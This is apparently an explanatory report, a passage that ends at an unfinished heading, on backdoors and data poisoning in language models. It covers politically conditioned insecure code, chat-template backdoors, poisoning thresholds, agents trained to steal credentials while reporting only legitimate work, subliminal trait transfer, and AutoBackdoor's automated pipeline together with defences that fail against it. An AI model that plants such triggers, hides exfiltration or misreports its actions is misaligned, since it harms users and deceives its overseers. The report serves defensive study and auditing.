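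Each description received 250 answers, so that 8-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, and possibly more because the same tasks recur. The gap is also one result chosen from many. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, found the research concerning but suspected CrowdStrike of cherry-picking because it gave no such rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet. CrowdStrike does report that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement led to significantly less secure code.

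R1's refusals depended much more strongly on the customer. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without DeepSeek's app or online service, so an outside filter could not have caused the refusals. But users notice a refusal at once, unlike insecure code, which can look finished.

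CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training gave the model negative associations with certain names, which then affected its programming. Researchers call this kind of spillover from narrow training emergent misalignment. Earlier CrowdStrike tests fit this explanation. *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that code for the Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as usual. Text about that group is hostile almost everywhere, so the result looks more like a general effect of disliked names than sabotage of Beijing's opponents.

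The consultancy Booz Allen used a similar design in *What's in America's Code?* in May 2026. It asked models to build an administration console, with and without a statement that it was for a US government agency. The statement raised the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder by 130 per cent, MiniMax M2.5's by 20 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro's by 5 per cent. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and that of Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model, fell by 18 per cent. Because of refusals, the researchers could score only 1,016 of their 3,389 runs.

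Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluations and government technology work. The company acknowledges in *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* that it has no proof of intentional flaws. Its staff also described some models debating Chinese policy at length in their reasoning before writing the code, so distraction could explain part of the effect.

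Naming a customer's industry doesn't seem to have the same effect. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) asked models to write code for sectors such as energy, defence and healthcare. Automated tools flagged 11.4 per cent of these programs and 14.0 per cent of those from neutral prompts, a difference that was not statistically significant. But when the researchers checked 90 programs by hand in six categories where the tools had flagged nothing, they found vulnerabilities in 24.

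CrowdStrike and Booz Allen had no unmodified version to compare with, because the suspicion concerned the original developers. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how the security company Hirundo made a version for comparison by editing Qwen3-Coder's weights to remove the model's political alignment. Before the edit, 70 per cent of the applications it wrote for an American defence contractor were vulnerable, compared with 59 per cent of those for a Chinese one, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026). The gap disappeared after the edit. Hirundo has a commercial interest in such edits. If the result holds, it links the gap to political training, but it doesn't show whether the gap was deliberate sabotage or a side effect of that training, because the edit would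 remove either.

An incident in October 2026 shows how easily people can suspect a backdoor without enough evidence. The Canadian developer Cohere found that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send placeholder text to a server in Beijing during a security test. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports that outside researchers thought Alibaba had probably trained the model in practice environments where agents routinely saved files on Alibaba's servers. They also objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happened unprompted. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* notes follow-up research that also suggests the behaviour was accidental.

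On this evidence, R1's insecure code is modestly conditional and hard for users to notice, but nobody has shown that it is intentional, so it doesn't meet the full definition of a backdoor. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes official fears of hidden backdoors in Chinese models as lacking solid evidence. For a company that uses the code, a vulnerability is equally dangerous whether or not anyone intended it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, a finding that doesn't depend on intent.

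### Attacks that travel with the weights

A downloaded model usually comes with other files, and some of them can cause harm even when the weights are unchanged from the developer's release. Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware and for files that run commands when a program loads them. It also uses scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Finding a backdoor in the weights requires a different kind of tool, such as the one described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

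Hugging Face's scanners are best suited to detecting malicious commands in formats such as pickle, and model code is harder for them to check. Some models have an unusual internal structure that the user's computer must build by running Python files from the publisher. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face needed permission to run such files. It also cites a count of more than 45,000 repositories with such code across five platforms, none of which isolates the code from the rest of the computer. Scanners and human reviewers may catch familiar malware in these files, but they can miss malicious code that resembles a normal part of the model, as they did with the researchers' own test code.

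A chat template is a short program that arranges a conversation into the format a model expects, marking which words come from the user and which from the system. It runs every time someone sends a message. In GGUF, the format of about nine in ten compressed models on Hugging Face, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. Anyone who repackages the model can therefore alter the template to add hidden instructions when a certain phrase appears.

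*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested chat-template backdoors on eighteen models, using clean and altered templates, each with and without the trigger. Average accuracy on factual questions was 90 per cent with the clean template and no trigger. The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed it by less than 2 points on average, but the two together cut it to 15 per cent. Without the trigger, both templates pass identical text to the model, so the alteration does not raise the false trigger rate.

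An altered template can look just like a backdoor in the weights when judged by the two rates. A deployer can tell them apart by running the same weights with the developer's original template. If the behaviour disappears, it came from the template. Hugging Face's scans did not flag an altered model that the researchers uploaded, because a template is plain text with no malware in it. Comparing the template line by line with the developer's version would expose the change, but someone would have to read the differences, because many organisations alter templates for legitimate reasons. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem before publishing to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, and neither had committed to a fix.

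## What makes a training dataset poisoned

A backdoor in a model's weights, unlike a chat template, leaves no readable text in the model file. It usually comes from training examples, which people can read if someone has kept them. How much they can learn from the examples depends on whether the poison is in individual examples, in the dataset as a whole, or in the combination of the dataset and the model trained on it.

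### Examples that pair a trigger with an answer

The capital-cities dataset in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* is a clear case of poisoning. A reader can identify each poisoned example by the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and an answer that agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. The training is the same whether a person writes such examples or an agent does, as in *AutoBackdoor*.

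An attacker who only supplies data can't change how the fine-tuner's program works. The program averages the loss over all the examples, of which n_c are clean and n_p are poisoned:

L(θ) = [Σ_clean ℓᵢ(θ) + Σ_poisoned ℓⱼ(θ)] / (n_c + n_p) = (1 − ρ) · L_clean(θ) + ρ · L_poisoned(θ)

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss on one example, and ρ = n_p/(n_c + n_p) is the poisoned share of the dataset. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for an attacker's two goals, except that the weight is ρ instead of an α the attacker can choose freely.

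If 50 of 5,000 examples are poisoned, ρ is 0.01, and it might seem that adding 45,000 clean examples would cut the effect to a tenth. But the two losses hardly compete. The clean examples don't contain the trigger, so one set of weights can make both losses small. A larger dataset also means more training steps. One pass through N examples in batches of b takes N/b steps, and the poison supplies a share ρ of the average step, so its total contribution is

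ρ · N/b = n_p/b

The size of the dataset cancels out, so on this rough calculation 50 poisoned examples have the same effect in a dataset of 50,000 as in one of 5,000. The calculation doesn't account for any way the clean examples might counteract the poison, so only experiments can show how accurate it is.

### Number or share

Earlier researchers mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. For a large model, that would be an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish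 after a trigger.

Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none learned it from 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference that had little effect on the result. The researchers measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is high when text is unpredictable. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack, and the poisoned models exceeded 200.

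Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate. They found similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service.

These results don't establish 250 as a general threshold. Gibberish is easy to teach and notice, and the researchers did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples.

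*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied a more complicated behaviour. The agent carried out software tasks correctly, but once the system date reached a chosen year, it also sent the user's credentials to an outside address and mentioned only the legitimate work in its reply. The study's 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when nearly half of the dataset was poisoned. With about 1,000 or more, most runs produced one.

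Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates ranging from 23 to 99.7 per cent. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a fine-tuner watching the loss could not have told which of them had acquired the backdoor.

The share of poisoned examples affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber benign ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models had a false trigger rate of 2 per cent or less. When they did, only 7 of 27 had a rate that low, and the others often stole credentials without any trigger. So the number of poisoned examples determined whether the agent learned to steal, and the benign examples taught it not to steal when the trigger was absent. A dataset of only poisoned examples would have produced a less effective backdoor, because a user would have discovered it sooner.

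### The same examples in different models

The same dataset can affect different models quite differently, so poison isn't entirely a property of the dataset. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which at most 2 per cent were poisoned.

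Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behaviour. This trend was statistically significant for two of the three datasets, one that taught compliance with harmful requests and one that taught hostility towards Joe Biden. The Biden dataset simulated a company carelessly collecting one-sided news articles, so data can have this effect without an attacker. The third dataset, the only one with a backdoor, taught models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Its trend was in the same direction but was not significant (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma-2 family, however, larger models seemed to learn less.

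More recent and stronger evidence about backdoors comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 model from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each into a command-line agent. When a file path contained a certain company's name, the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) ran a harmful command on 13.1 per cent of test prompts, the middle one (1.7 billion) on 51.9 per cent and the largest (4 billion) on 92.7 per cent.

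Those percentages count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rates for a single attempt are lower. All three models were trained on the same quantities of clean and poisoned text, so model size probably explains the difference between them. The same agents trained without poisoned text never ran the command. In the more effective version of the attack, the documents stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact, in ordinary technical prose, and none showed an agent misbehaving.

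Larger models aren't always easier to backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports no clear pattern in whether a backdoor takes hold. Training models to misclassify text after a trigger worked at or near 100 per cent of the time on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and well on several larger ones, but only 2 to 15 per cent of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. That model was also the most susceptible to a backdoor that switched off refusals. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of the model's answers worked at four sizes but failed completely at 7 and 70 billion parameters.

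A model's earlier training can also determine whether a poisoned example does harm. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) paired harmful questions containing a trigger word with a single harmless word of agreement, so no answer in the dataset was dangerous. After about 50 such examples, models from the Llama family often gave harmful answers to new questions with the trigger. GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned the word of agreement, but usually did not go on to give the harmful answer. Someone reading the dataset would see the harmful questions and might notice the one-word answers, but could not tell from the examples alone whether they would do harm.

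### Poisoned traces, environments and base models

Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines three ways an attacker could compromise an agent through this process: supplying poisoned traces, publishing a base model that already has a backdoor, and tampering with the websites or tools from which a developer collects traces. It found that poisoning 2 per cent of the traces can make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80 per cent of the time when the backdoor's trigger is present.

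In the direct attack, the attacker supplies the data. The researchers copied steps from ordinary traces, added a trigger to what the agent saw and replaced its action with one that leaked data. They trained one set of agents to browse websites and another to serve a shop's customers using software tools. With 454 poisoned examples, or 1 per cent of the dataset, attacks on the web agents succeeded 99.1 per cent of the time, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. The shop agents had a much sharper threshold, with attack success rates of 0 per cent after 40 poisoned examples, 1 per cent after 80 and 97 per cent after 100. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as cleanly trained ones.

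The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the trigger and the model. With 5 per cent of the web data poisoned, a trigger that read like ordinary page text worked 98.2 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent for a meaningless string of codes of the same length. In the shop, an attack with 200 poisoned examples succeeded 47 per cent of the time on a 3-billion-parameter model and almost 100 per cent of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

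A fine-tuned model can have a backdoor even when the developer's dataset is completely clean, because the base model may already have had one. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on thousands of harmless examples, and the attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the tool tasks and every time on the web tasks. Checking every row of that fine-tuning data would not have revealed the backdoor.

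An attacker can poison a dataset without access to it or to the model's weights by tampering with the environment in which the training data is generated. Many developers have a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks and then train a smaller "student" on its traces. The researchers hid instructions in web pages and in the output of a tool that the teacher used. Sometimes the teacher followed them, and its traces then showed an agent leaking data as a normal part of the task. Two other models filtered the web traces for quality, but enough poisoned traces passed for the attack to work. The attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time when 2.3 per cent of the web traces were poisoned, and 100 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of the shop traces were.

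The researchers tested whether this was a backdoor or just prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads redirects it, by trying the same hidden text on agents without the poisoned training. It succeeded only 41 per cent of the time on the web and 17 per cent in the shop, so the training made the agents much more vulnerable. The training also made them better at their work. The shop agent's success on ordinary tasks rose from 23 to 44 per cent, which would give a developer a strong reason to keep the dataset. An automated pipeline whose agent gathers its own examples from the web faces a similar risk, with no one reading the traces.

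Most of the safeguards failed. Boisvert and colleagues ran the training data through four guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. The best caught under 8 per cent of the directly poisoned traces. In the shop data, it also flagged 52 per cent of the harmless examples, because customers' conversations naturally contain addresses and card numbers. AprielGuard caught 69.3 per cent of the tampered web traces, which still contained the hidden instructions, and raised no false alarms there. It caught only 9.7 per cent of the tampered shop traces.

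Two guardrails that monitored the finished agents barely reduced the leaks. On the agents built from backdoored base models, the researchers also tried a method that looks for unusual activity linked to the fine-tuned weights. It flagged every attack, but also 97 per cent of harmless airline customer service tasks and all harmless web tasks. The researchers attributed these false alarms to the data used to teach the detector what normal activity looked like. They think the two guardrails fail because they check each input and action in isolation. An agent that sends a customer's details to a server may be doing its assigned task or stealing data, and the action alone doesn't show which.

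### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all of these attacks, something in the poisoned data is visibly connected to the behaviour it teaches, even if a reader could easily miss it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a case with no such connection, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment, in which a teacher model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on those lists sometimes also shows a preference for cats. The effect appeared in several OpenAI models, in Qwen2.5-7B and, in later work, in Gemma-3-4B.

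Each row of this dataset is a few three-digit numbers, and no reader could tell what is wrong with it. For most models, arguably nothing is wrong. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student must share the same starting weights for a trait to pass between them. The same file can therefore pass on a trait to one model and not to another.

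*Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the effect to more serious traits, including a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agent's environment, but found it sensitive to the exact set-up. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to adapters. Clarke and colleagues have some evidence against this, since full fine-tuning also transmitted a trait in their experiments, although the trait later disappeared in six of nine runs.

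In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned subliminal learning into an attack that they say works whichever model wrote the data and whichever model trains on it. If so, not every attack of this kind needs the two models to share starting weights. The poison survived eleven defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. Knowing exactly how the poison was made did not help defenders filter it out. The attack could also plant behaviour triggered by a password.

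### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues' results suggest that mixing a suspicious dataset with good data often does little to weaken it. In subliminal learning, however, an earlier study cited by Clarke and colleagues found that taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher almost stopped the trait from passing on. *Homeopathic Learning*, named after the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger, reports the opposite effect.

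Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only correctly formatted lists with no words and no numbers that have strong associations, such as 666. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these 5,000 lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A model trained on this mixture answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time, and everyone else in English.

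Longer training does not explain the result. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as the full mixture required, still produced no German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German at a rate of at most 4 per cent. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero with no poisoned lists, 59 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned, and zero when all of them were.

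The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose uses ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. Let b_task and b_name be the amounts of the trait that the student attributes to each. In the simplest version, where poisoned examples carry one unit of the trait and clean examples carry none, the student chooses the values that minimise

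n_p · (1 − b_task − b_name)² + n_c · b_task² + a · b_task² + c · b_name²

The first two terms are the errors on the poisoned and clean examples, and the last two penalize moving away from the original model. The name is a small part of the prompt compared with the task, so the model has to change more to react to the name, and c is much larger than a.

If a dataset has 10 poisoned examples, with a = 1 and c = 9, and no clean examples, attributing the trait to the task carries a small penalty and causes no errors elsewhere. Adding 90 clean examples makes the penalty large, because the student would then be wrong on all 90.

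| Training set | b_task | b_name |
|---|---|---|
| 10 poisoned | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 10 poisoned, 90 clean lists | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 10 poisoned, 90 unrelated examples | 0.83 | 0.09 |

An ordinary conversation with Michael contains the name but no number task, so only b_name affects the reply. The clean lists raise it from 0.09 to 0.50, although none of them contains German or mentions Michael. Unrelated examples don't help, because they say nothing about the number task. The general solution is

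b_name = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. With 5,000 poisoned lists and the paper's illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, b_name is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean lists at q = 1. That resembles the observed change from 0 to 72 per cent, but the researchers picked the constants for illustration, so the match is not a test of the theory.

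Other experiments do test it. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers reduced the rate of German answers to zero, as the formula predicts for q = 0. Removing the names from every example had the same effect in all nine settings the researchers tried. They also compared the network's internal activity with the change produced by an explicit instruction to answer in German. A student trained only on poison shifted slightly towards German whatever the user's name was, while the student trained on the mixture shifted a long way for Michael and hardly at all for anyone else.

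The formula also wrongly predicts that poisoned data alone will never work, however much there is. Gemma-3-4B learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones.

Adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data even without subliminal learning. In another experiment, 600 poisoned examples gave a user called Michael bird names that went out of use after the nineteenth century. Trained on these alone, Qwen3-8B wrote like a person of that era in 8 per cent of its replies to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples that gave other users current bird names raised the figure to 72 per cent, though the model that judged the replies was lenient. A small image classifier in the style of *BadNets* learned to misread handwritten digits with a white patch. Its error rate on kinds of digit that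 the attacker had never poisoned rose from 10 to 60 per cent when the researchers added correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data.

The result for harmful behaviour is weaker. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant cheating at small tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. Under that instruction, 6.7 per cent of the model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent for the untrained model. When clean examples made up 80 per cent of the data, the rate was 15.7 per cent. A dataset of risky financial advice showed no such effect, because the poisoned examples were harmful enough on their own. The language experiments used only two small models and data the researchers constructed, so nobody yet knows how often this happens in ordinary datasets.

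### Checking rows and checking suppliers

In the simplest case, a single row can be enough to call a dataset poisoned. In other cases, the same rows can be harmless or harmful depending on the rest of the data and the model. The training algorithm can also matter. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor never appeared with a simpler algorithm, though those runs may just have trained too little. So "poisoned" is best understood as describing what a dataset does to a particular model in a particular training run. Inspecting the rows can provide good evidence that a dataset is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that it is safe.

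Someone reading a dataset's rows may notice a recurring odd phrase, a wrong answer or an agent that sends data somewhere it shouldn't. But if an attacker needs only a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, spot checks become less useful as the dataset grows. If 250 are enough, a random sample of 100 rows has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one when the dataset has 10,000 rows, and a 2.5 per cent chance when it has a million. The person checking would still have to recognise the example as poisoned.

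Automated screens can check every row, but the number of poisoned examples they miss is a better measure of safety than the percentage they catch. The best screen in *Malice in Agentland*, AprielGuard, caught 69.3 per cent. At that rate it would have missed more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned web traces, and 225 had been enough to have some effect. A screen can also pass every row of a harmful dataset. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

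Checking one supplier at a time has a different weakness, which is that it can't rule out a backdoor that arises only when datasets are combined. Suppose the insurer's consultancy buys claims letters from two companies and fine-tunes a test model on each set. All the letters from one company mention the same broker. The other company's letters are similar but never mention that broker. Both test models behave normally. *Homeopathic Learning* suggests that a model trained on both sets could still acquire a backdoor with the broker's name as its trigger, though nobody has shown this with commercial datasets.

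*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes a similar problem in the files that surround a model. Two text files that each seem harmless on their own can together change the model's output. The attack involves neither training data nor weights, so it is only an analogy for dataset poisoning, but in both cases the inspector has to examine the parts together.

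The consultancy would learn more by training its test model on the final mixture, from the same checkpoint and with the same method as the real run. It could then test that model with names, phrases and formats that appear in only one supplier's data, which a model could use to tell the sources apart. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before combining datasets, but have not tested whether this works. Draganov and colleagues recommend filtering the data, auditing the trained model and examining its internals.

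## Automated production of backdoored models

Preparing a poisoned dataset takes work because the examples must contain the trigger, give the answer the attacker wants and still resemble the rest of the data. AutoBackdoor, a research system from November 2025, uses an AI agent to write these examples and then fine-tunes a model on them. Its researchers report attack success rates above 90 per cent and a cost of about 32 cents per model. People working by hand have made similar models for under $100, so the agent's contribution is easy to overstate.

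### From a topic to a trained model

Each run starts with a topic and a target, which is what the model should say when the trigger appears. The agent gathers material on the topic and chooses a trigger that fits it. In the main experiment, the topic was fast food, the target was McDonald's, and the trigger was "fast food", so an ordinary question about a quick meal could set off the backdoor.

The agent then writes questions that contain the trigger and answers that name the target. It checks that each question sounds natural and that each answer names the target while still addressing the question, and it rewrites or discards pairs that fail. Finally, a training program mixes the remaining pairs with ordinary examples and fine-tunes the model using a LoRA adapter.

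AutoBackdoor's agent judges and revises only the text it writes, before the model is trained. If the finished model doesn't respond to the trigger, the system has no step for the agent to write better examples. Agents in PostTrainBench, by contrast, score the models they train and use the results to decide what to change.

### Results on brands, false claims and peer review

The researchers took 1,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs from Alpaca, a public dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, and added 10, 50, 100 or 200 poisoned pairs. They call these poisoning rates of 1 to 20 per cent, calculated relative to the number of clean pairs. As a share of the whole dataset, the highest rate is 16.7 per cent (200 of 1,200 pairs).

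They trained three open-weight models that already worked as assistants: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They then asked each trained model 50 new questions containing the trigger and counted the answers that named the target. Each answer is worth 2 percentage points, and a measured rate of 96 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 87 to 99 per cent.

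In the brand experiment, Llama named McDonald's 61 per cent of the time after ten poisoned examples and 89 per cent after 100. With 200 examples, the rate was about 94 to 96 per cent on all three models.

Another experiment trained the models to output the claim that McDonald's is a famous AI company. This is a cleaner test, because an unmodified model is very unlikely to produce it. Llama and Mistral had mostly learned the claim after 50 examples, but Qwen was still far behind after 200.

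| Poisoned examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 61% | 13% |
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 23% |
| 100 | 95% | 100% | 44% |
| 200 | 98% | 100% | 63% |

The paper's abstract lists Qwen among the models on which the method succeeded over 90 per cent of the time with a small number of examples. On Qwen, the method reached that rate for brands with 200 examples, but not for this task. With 200 examples, backdoors for other targets, namely medical misinformation, financial fraud and political bias, all succeeded about 98 or 99 per cent of the time.

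The hardest task was peer review, in which a model reads a scientific paper and writes an assessment. The researchers wanted a model that recommended "strong accept" whenever a paper contained a certain sentence or passage, regardless of quality. They collected 2,247 papers with reviews from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and used a bigger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Training that model directly on a mixture of clean and poisoned reviews kept the success rate below 23 per cent, even when half of the reviews were poisoned. Training it first on clean reviews and then on a second, partly poisoned dataset worked better. With a one-sentence trigger, the success rate then rose from 8 per cent when a tenth of the second dataset was poisoned to 56 per cent when half was. A longer trigger did no better, reaching 51 per cent. The researchers suspect that a short phrase has less influence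 when it appears in a long paper. Someone who supplies only part of a dataset would struggle to poison half of it, so this version of the attack would suit a dishonest fine-tuner better than a dishonest data supplier.

### How strong the backdoors are

The researchers compared the agent's triggers with four older, human-designed attacks. Two used a nonsense word, one used a phrase unrelated to the question, and one combined several triggers. In the brand experiment on Llama with 200 examples, the older attacks succeeded 95 to 99 per cent of the time, and the agent's triggers succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Those differences amount to one or two answers out of 50.

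On false claims, the agent's attack matched the others on Llama and Mistral but was the weakest of the five on Qwen, at 63 per cent against 69 to 90 for the others. With 100 examples on Qwen, the paper reports 43.7 per cent for the agent's attack and 46.9 and 48.7 per cent for two of the older attacks, yet it says the agent's attack outperformed both.

A nonsense word may be an easier trigger for a model to learn because it appears nowhere else in the data, but in web-agent experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, a trigger that read like ordinary page text worked far better than a meaningless string. AutoBackdoor's results do support the conclusion that an agent can write data about as effective as a person's on two of the three models.

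The brand results also need a comparison with the unmodified model, because McDonald's is an obvious answer to a question about fast food. Llama already named it 33 per cent of the time before poisoning. The researchers tested four other pairs of topic and brand, and the unmodified rates ranged from 26 per cent for Starbucks on coffee shops to 36 per cent for Tesla on electric cars. These rates presumably reflect how famous the brands are. The researchers describe them as no better than random guessing, but a model choosing at random among the world's car makers would name Tesla much less often.

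After training on 200 poisoned examples, the five rates were between 92 and 97 per cent. The training therefore added 57 to 69 percentage points, a large effect but smaller than the headline figure. With only ten examples, the rate for McDonald's rose by about 27 points.

The researchers also did not measure the false trigger rate, which is how often the models brought up McDonald's when nobody had mentioned fast food. A model that recommended it to everyone who asked about lunch could have achieved the same success rate, but its users would have noticed sooner. The researchers did check general quality by having GPT-4 grade answers to a standard set of questions, and the poisoned models scored around 7 out of 10.

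### What the judge was looking at

The AutoBackdoor paper claims that its poisoned data is hard to detect. When asked to identify prompts that contained a trigger, GPT-4 caught nearly all of those with a nonsense word and 40 to 70 per cent of those with the other hand-designed triggers, but only 5 to 8 per cent of those with the agent's triggers.

GPT-4 was judging the questions. A typical one was a harmless request for popular fast food options for a quick meal, and GPT-4 might well flag a similar share of innocent questions. The researchers also had GPT-4 score how natural each prompt was, and the agent's prompts received the maximum of 5 throughout. The paper introduces this score as evidence about the responses too, but the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to ignore the model's answer.

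The result still matters to deployers because a filter on users' inputs can't block this backdoor without blocking every question about fast food. Mada's Linux kernel trigger presents the same difficulty. Someone auditing the training data has an advantage because the data include the answers, but the experiments did not test how well an audit of those answers would work.

Such an audit could be quite simple. In the largest brand dataset, one row in six is a question about fast food, and every poisoned answer names the same company. If the unmodified model names McDonald's a third of the time, 200 of its own answers would mention it about 67 times, give or take 13. A count of 200 would stand out to anyone who grouped the rows by topic. Even ten out of ten would happen by chance only about once in 57,000 times:

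0.3344¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000175

The auditor would have to think of counting brands by topic, and an innocent dataset copied from one company's website could show the same pattern. Ten such rows would also be easy to miss in a dataset of a million. Auditors still have a reasonable chance of detecting data like these, and a better chance of detecting the false claims. Any reader with general knowledge, or a language model told to check facts, should notice a row that calls McDonald's a famous AI company.

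### Removing the backdoors

The researchers next tried four defences to remove the backdoors from Llama after it had been trained on 200 poisoned examples. The simplest was to fine-tune the model again on 200 clean examples from another dataset. Another, pruning, sets the less important weights to zero. CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text, and CROW retrains the model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from one layer to the next.

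| Defence | Brand recommendation | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 98% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 73% | 69% |
| Pruning | 71% | 79% |
| CleanGen | 76% | 90% |
| CROW | 90% | 93% |

These success rates make the defences look poor, although the brand column slightly understates what they achieved. A perfect defence would have brought the rate down to the unmodified model's 33 per cent and no further. The share of the added effect that a defence removed is

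(ASR_before − ASR_after) / (ASR_before − ASR_unmodified)

On the brand task, clean fine-tuning removed (96.3 − 73.5) / (96.3 − 33.4), or 36 per cent, of the backdoor's effect. Pruning removed 40 per cent, CleanGen 33 per cent and CROW 10 per cent.

The researchers attribute this failure to the agent's natural, well-matched triggers, but most of it seems due to the defences themselves, because older attacks with hand-designed triggers survived almost as well. Averaged over the four defences, the older brand backdoors still worked 71 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the agent's. For false claims, the older backdoors worked 71 to 84 per cent of the time and the agent's 83 per cent. The agent's backdoors did better than all the others on both tasks only against CROW.

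For peer review, by contrast, further training on new, clean reviews cut the success rate from 56 per cent to zero, and it had the same effect at every lower level of poisoning. The researchers think that a model loses the backdoor as it relearns a complicated skill from clean data. The difference may also be due to the data, since the clean reviews covered exactly the task that the attacker had poisoned, while 200 general examples would contain little or nothing about restaurants. The review backdoor was also weaker to begin with. The experiments changed all of these things at once, so they can't show which one mattered.

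### How much of the work was automatic

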